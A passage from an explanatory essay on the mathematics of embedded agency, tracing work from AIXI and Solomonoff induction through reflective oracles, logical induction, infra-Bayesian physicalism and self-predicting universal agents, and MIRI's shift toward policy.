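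The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter chose this worst case because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis is guaranteed to predict them. The action sequence that causes the failure is also uncomputable. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, or whether it would behave well in reasonable environments when it makes its own choices. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define a related agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. This agent is also uncertain about its own behavior, but according to Wyeth and Hutter, it is less general than joint AIXI because it assumes that the agent and the environment are independent.

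The paper therefore shows that one variant can fail to learn under hostile conditions. It doesn't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil, neglect useful upgrades or fall into the erratic behavior that Christiano described, and it doesn't test whether bridge hypotheses would do better.

They also prove that the joint mixture eventually learns to predict any computable deterministic environment if its probabilities for each next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions, provided that the interaction never ends. It is not known whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. Rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the version with the better learning guarantee always assigns probability 1 to another observation.

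## How MIRI moved from Solomonoff induction to embedded agency

In 2014 and 2015, MIRI turned Bensinger's objection into mathematical problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's technical agenda, which included naturalized induction and logical uncertainty, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone can't show that a machine more intelligent than people is safe, because it may find plans its designers never imagined. The designers would also need an exact description of the problem the machine is supposed to solve.

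Soares and Fallenstein used the example of chess, citing Poe and Shannon, to describe work that nobody had yet done for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. In Yudkowsky's 2015 dialogue, by contrast, Solomonoff has already done for reasoning what Shannon did for chess.

### Two problems without an exact statement

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a fuller account. MIRI announced the paper on 22 January 2015 (*New report*, 2015). It separates the problem of induction from the problem of interaction. The induction problem is to work out from observations what universe you are in, when that universe contains you and runs your computations. The interaction problem is to achieve goals in that universe.

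Solomonoff's version of the induction problem has three parts. The possible environments are all the programs, the score for predictions is logarithmic loss, and an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its program. Soares asked what should replace each part for an agent inside its environment.

- **Environments.** Most programs don't contain the agent, so it would be strange to test it on all of them. But nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may differ from today's theories as much as quantum mechanics differs from Newton's.
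- **Score.** An agent inside the world could build a new sensor or make its surroundings easier to predict. Solomonoff's score has no rule for whether either deserves credit.
- **Weights.** Someone has to define what makes one possible reality simpler than another.

Soares expected exact answers to be uncomputable, like Solomonoff induction itself. He wanted them as a standard for judging practical programs.

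He also explained why limiting how long each program may run would not be enough to fix Solomonoff induction. An inductor with such a limit takes longer than the limit to run all its programs. Like AIXItl facing its copy, it therefore has no hypothesis that contains itself, and it assigns zero probability to its own existence. One of its fast programs might still predict its observations well, so the objection applies more to its model of the world than to its forecasts.

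Soares illustrated the interaction problem with a new version of his 2014 heat game. An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation that would let it take all ten, but the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent *could have* taken all ten depends on its hardware, which Hutter's model leaves out.

Specifying a goal is also difficult when the agent's model of the world can be an arbitrary program. Soares imagines scoring an agent by how much diamond it makes, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Scoring the agent this way requires finding the carbon atoms in the program's memory, but a program that simulates quantum physics may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom. Dai had run into this problem in 2002, and it still had no general solution.

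### Reflective oracles

Solomonoff induction is more powerful than every program it considers, so none of its hypotheses contains a predictor as good as Solomonoff induction. Theorists can give programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. But an ordinary oracle that predicts programs can't predict programs that use the same oracle. A stronger oracle can predict those, but not programs that use the stronger oracle.

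Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a solution in *Reflective Oracles*. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that machine uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A machine could query the oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

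- If 1 − r is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then r is 1 and the machine never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then r is 0 and the machine always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If r is one half, the machine's probability is exactly one half and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle meets these conditions for all machines at once.

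Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, used such an oracle to build a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a machine with access to the oracle, and the predictor, which is a mixture of these hypotheses, is also such a machine. If a machine might run forever without output, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability.

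Putnam's construction, in which the environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, no longer defeats this predictor. The predictor's forecast converges to 50%, and the environment gets random answers when it queries the oracle for the less likely bit. The predictor still loses about one bit per step, but the sequence is random, so no other predictor with the same oracle does much better.

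The change also lets agents reason about equally powerful opponents. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents which judge actions by what they cause will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player chooses heads half the time. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Such an agent can therefore fail Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge by defecting against an opponent it recognizes as an exact copy of itself.

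Reflective oracles remove the assumption that a reasoner must be more powerful than its world, but they still assume unlimited computing power, and no such oracles exist in the real world. As with Solomonoff's predictions, a computer can approximate some of them in the limit, but there is no way to tell when the approximation is close. Agents that use these oracles also start with a description of what would happen after each possible action, which Soares said nobody knew how to define for an agent inside its world. Filling in the missing probability also removes what Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret as AIXI's estimate of its risk of death.

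Belonging to its own class also helps a predictor learn partial patterns. In some sequences, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no program. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if someone chooses the odd-numbered bits based on the inductor's predictions. Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the reflective version always learns it.

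The proof uses a hypothesis in the reflective mixture that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the mixture's own forecasts for the odd bits. If describing this hypothesis takes 100 bits, the mixture's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most 100 bits. Both have the same loss on the odd bits, and the hypothesis loses nothing on the even bits, so the mixture can lose at most 100 bits on all the even bits together. It loses at least 0.152 bits each time it gives the correct even bit a probability below 90%, so this can happen at most 657 times, however long the sequence is.

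Ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn the same rule if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Kusum also covers rules that involve chance, such as "each even bit repeats the previous one 80% of the time". It is still an open question whether the rescaled version of ordinary Solomonoff induction can learn such rules.

### Logical induction

A reasoner with a reflective oracle still knows everything that follows from its hypotheses. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of a box containing an elaborate contraption to show why this is unrealistic. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Probability theory can describe someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box. It assumes that anyone who does know can immediately say where the ball will come out, but a person with a complete blueprint could still be unsure.

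An agent smaller than its world can never work out all the consequences of even a correct theory. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why giving the agent a prior over mathematical statements and updating on each new proof fails to solve this problem. No computable prior is consistent with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory, and as the agent learns more true theorems, its probabilities can swing back and forth instead of settling.

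*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the prior with a market. The probability of a mathematical statement is the price of a note that pays $1 if someone proves it. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these notes, and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader that can calculate its trades in time polynomial in the number of days can exploit the market.

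Suppose the market opens a new note each day on whether another digit of π is a 7, and always prices it at 30 cents. About a tenth of the digits computed so far are sevens. If that continues, a trader who sells one note a day receives 30 cents and pays out 10 on average, so the profits grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the prices have to settle near 10 cents, unless some quick calculation predicts the digits better.

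To construct such prices, the algorithm lists all the eligible traders and combines their trades into one "supertrader", adding more traders each day. It then finds prices at which the supertrader buys and sells nothing. All of this is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction.

*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as a computable approximation to a probability distribution that dominates Solomonoff's mixture. This doesn't contradict Putnam, because the algorithm's prices on any given day don't dominate every computable predictor, and no program can compute the distribution they approach in the limit.

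Logical induction drops the assumption that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, calls it a "partial solution". The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so the prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time, just as the constant in the dominance bound can be larger than the amount of data. The theory also does not explain where the reasoner is in the physical world or how it should choose its actions.

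### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, tried to solve the problem of location directly, starting with a different kind of hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of it open. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, mentions a hypothesis that describes the even bits of a sequence and leaves the odd ones open. This hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, one for each way the odd bits could behave. The agent judges a plan by how well it does in the worst case the set allows, so it can use what it knows about a world without having a complete model of it.

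In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel apply this to naturalized induction. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the physical state of the world. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running.

Suppose a calculator next to a rock is multiplying 17 by 23. The agent's hypothesis leaves the result open and connects each possible result to a physical state. The display would show 381 if the answer were 381, and 391 if it were 391. The rock would look the same either way, so only the calculator is running the multiplication. An agent that was already certain of 391 couldn't make this comparison, and the bridge transform would treat nearly every program as always running.

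The agent can find where in the world its decisions take place by applying the same test to its own program. AIXI has a fixed rule connecting its environment to its observations, but here the connection follows from the hypothesis, so evidence can count for or against it. This is closer to the bridge hypotheses Bensinger wanted than reflective oracles or logical induction are.

But the theory restricts goals in an odd way, because an agent of this type can never prefer that fewer computations run. Most people would prefer that a computation amounting to someone's torture didn't run, so the theory seems unable to represent an ordinary human value. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to it and knew of no solution without some strange philosophical consequence. Kosoy had also made little progress on the theory's other open problems, but still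 thought it was the best guess about naturalized induction.

### AIXI as the contrast case

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both at MIRI, named the group of problems in *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared as a series of illustrated posts in 2018. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, has no fixed list of inputs and outputs, and can alter her own mind.

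AIXI is a model of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant admit they use it as "a bit of a foil", but they also say it makes them feel they understand how Alexei works, and they want a theory that does the same for Emmy.

They object that AIXI achieves its results by being far bigger than any environment it has to learn about, not that it is impossible to run. They imagine a programmer complaining that a theorist's model would take too long to compute, and side with the theorist, who only wants to understand something that also matters for practical programs. Real agents need more than an approximate solution to AIXI's problem, because they also face problems that AIXI doesn't have.

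One difficulty arises when the true world isn't among an agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant accept that dominance still limits AIXI's prediction loss then, but the weights of its hypotheses may oscillate forever, and events to which it gives a probability of 70% may not happen 70% of the time. Kusum has since proved that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction gets these frequencies right in the long run on every sequence, which solves that part of the difficulty for reasoners with an oracle. There is still no comparable guarantee about actions. The known proofs that AIXI or its variants act well assume that the environment is among the hypotheses.

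Another problem is what it means for an agent to consider an action it won't take. AIXI can run an environment's program with any action as input and observe the result. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has to reason about its own program as it chooses between $5 and $10, searching for a proof about how much money each choice would bring.

1. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 would bring $5 and taking the $10 would bring nothing. It then takes the $5.
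2. "The agent takes the $10" is now false. In logic, a false statement implies anything, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true.
3. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim itself. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

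Better evidence doesn't help, because the agent's conclusion is correct as a piece of logic.

Demski and Garrabrant call such problems sources of confusion rather than predictions of how an AI will fail. They don't expect a future system to cause a disaster because it is "bad at counterfactuals". They think people's basic concepts of choice and agency stop making sense for an agent inside its world, and that it would be unwise to build very powerful machines while relying on those concepts. They compare their work to science driven by curiosity rather than engineering that starts from a requirement.

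This makes their case harder to refute, but also weaker as a reason to do the research. The $5 example shows that one natural definition of a good decision fails, but not that developers need a better one to make an AI safe. Demski and Garrabrant say that they haven't tried to settle that question. They also note that human brains evolved without anyone understanding any of this.

### Whether the two attitudes conflict

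Yudkowsky's favorable dialogue about Solomonoff induction reappeared on LessWrong in 2021, three years after *Embedded Agency*. It may seem odd that people at the same institute recommended the method as the best formal theory of reasoning and also used it as the main example of what such theories lack.

The two attitudes are mostly compatible, and MIRI's researchers held both in 2015. The conference slides for Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor's paper describe Solomonoff induction and AIXI as definitions of perfect predictors and agents that are "not exactly right, but a large step forward". Soares praised Solomonoff for defining a problem so clearly that an ideal solution followed easily, and wanted someone to do the same for naturalized induction. In the dialogue, Blaine also concedes that the method does not distinguish logical truths from facts about the world, a gap close to the one logical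 induction was meant to fill.

Muehlhauser and Altair had claimed that real reasoners should imitate Solomonoff induction as closely as their resources allow, though Yudkowsky, for his own reasons, didn't think approximation was the way to build an AI. Soares's argument conflicts with their claim. If he is right, a machine that followed their advice would get better at a problem that isn't quite the one it faces.

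### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by a mostly Google group that included Hutter, extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent and how it learns. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about everything else. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it can fail because there is no guarantee that any of its hypotheses matches those actions. The Google framework uses reflective oracles to guarantee a match.

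This changes how the agent plays against its copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If c is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, cooperating earns 3c on average and defecting earns c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 4c. The agent therefore cooperates if c is above 5/7, about 71%. It cooperates with an exact copy, because c is then close to 1.

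The Solomonoff prior encourages this reasoning because it gives more probability to universes with similar agents. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, adding a second copy might take only 20 more bits to specify its location, while adding an unrelated agent would take another 1,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, under such a prior, an agent's behavior always carries some information about its surroundings. But that may be very little information, and the agent needs to be 71% sure in this game.

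The agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Many philosophers reject this theory because an action can be good news without causing anything good. The framework doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows what a universal agent would do if it accepted the theory, and it gives a reason why similar agents might come to expect similar behavior from each other.

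Self-prediction lets the agent consider universes in which an accident changes how it behaves later, a possibility AIXI leaves out. But the agent still takes turns with the world, with a fixed set of actions and observations, so a newly attached sensor has no place in the model. The agent also needs unlimited computing power. The main convergence result guarantees only that each agent ends up doing roughly what is best by its own beliefs, which can be wrong about things it has never tried. The hope that the framework will set a "gold standard" for agents that learn among other agents is therefore close to what Solomonoff said about his own method in 1997.

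### Where the research went

MIRI now does little of this work. It concentrated on agent foundations, its name for this research, from 2013, then moved most of its effort to more engineering-heavy projects between 2017 and 2020. According to Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of its research page, MIRI now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers. MIRI said it moved to policy and communications because they seemed the most promising way to serve its mission, so the change is poor evidence about whether the mathematics was on the right track.

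Former MIRI researchers looked for another place to continue agent foundations research, but a network that applied for grants on behalf of several of them received only small amounts. Some of the most direct work on embedded versions of Solomonoff induction now comes from people who still start from AIXI. Kusum wrote the 2026 paper on reflective oracles during a fellowship, with Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar of AIXI Labs as mentors.

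### The Cartesian model as a simplification

This later work supports the view that separating the agent from its environment was a useful simplification, not a mistake. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a "first approximation" to real agents that has been productive in statistics, economics and computer science. Researchers needed the original Solomonoff induction to define the reflective version. Kusum's proof about partial patterns uses the dominance bound almost unchanged, and the Google framework keeps the Solomonoff prior.

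The simplification also does no harm in many cases. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, so an astronomer can leave the forecaster out of the model. But a traffic forecast can change the traffic, because drivers who hear that a road will be clear may all choose it.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that the separation between agent and environment is an approximation but argue that it breaks down as AI systems become smarter. A chess program can't edit its own code or cover its own camera. A machine that can do both needs to predict the results, and the Cartesian model leaves out the most in such cases. More computing power can fix the errors in an ordinary approximation, but not this one. For example, Soares's limited inductor still gives itself a probability of zero after its limits are raised, because its own running time rises with them.

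The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the Cartesian model is used for. The model has needed very little correction as a theory of how to predict a sequence that the predictor doesn't affect. But it leaves out facts that a machine would need if it could change its own hardware, so it is incomplete as a design for one. None of its proposed successors yet supplies all of those facts in a form that a computer could use.
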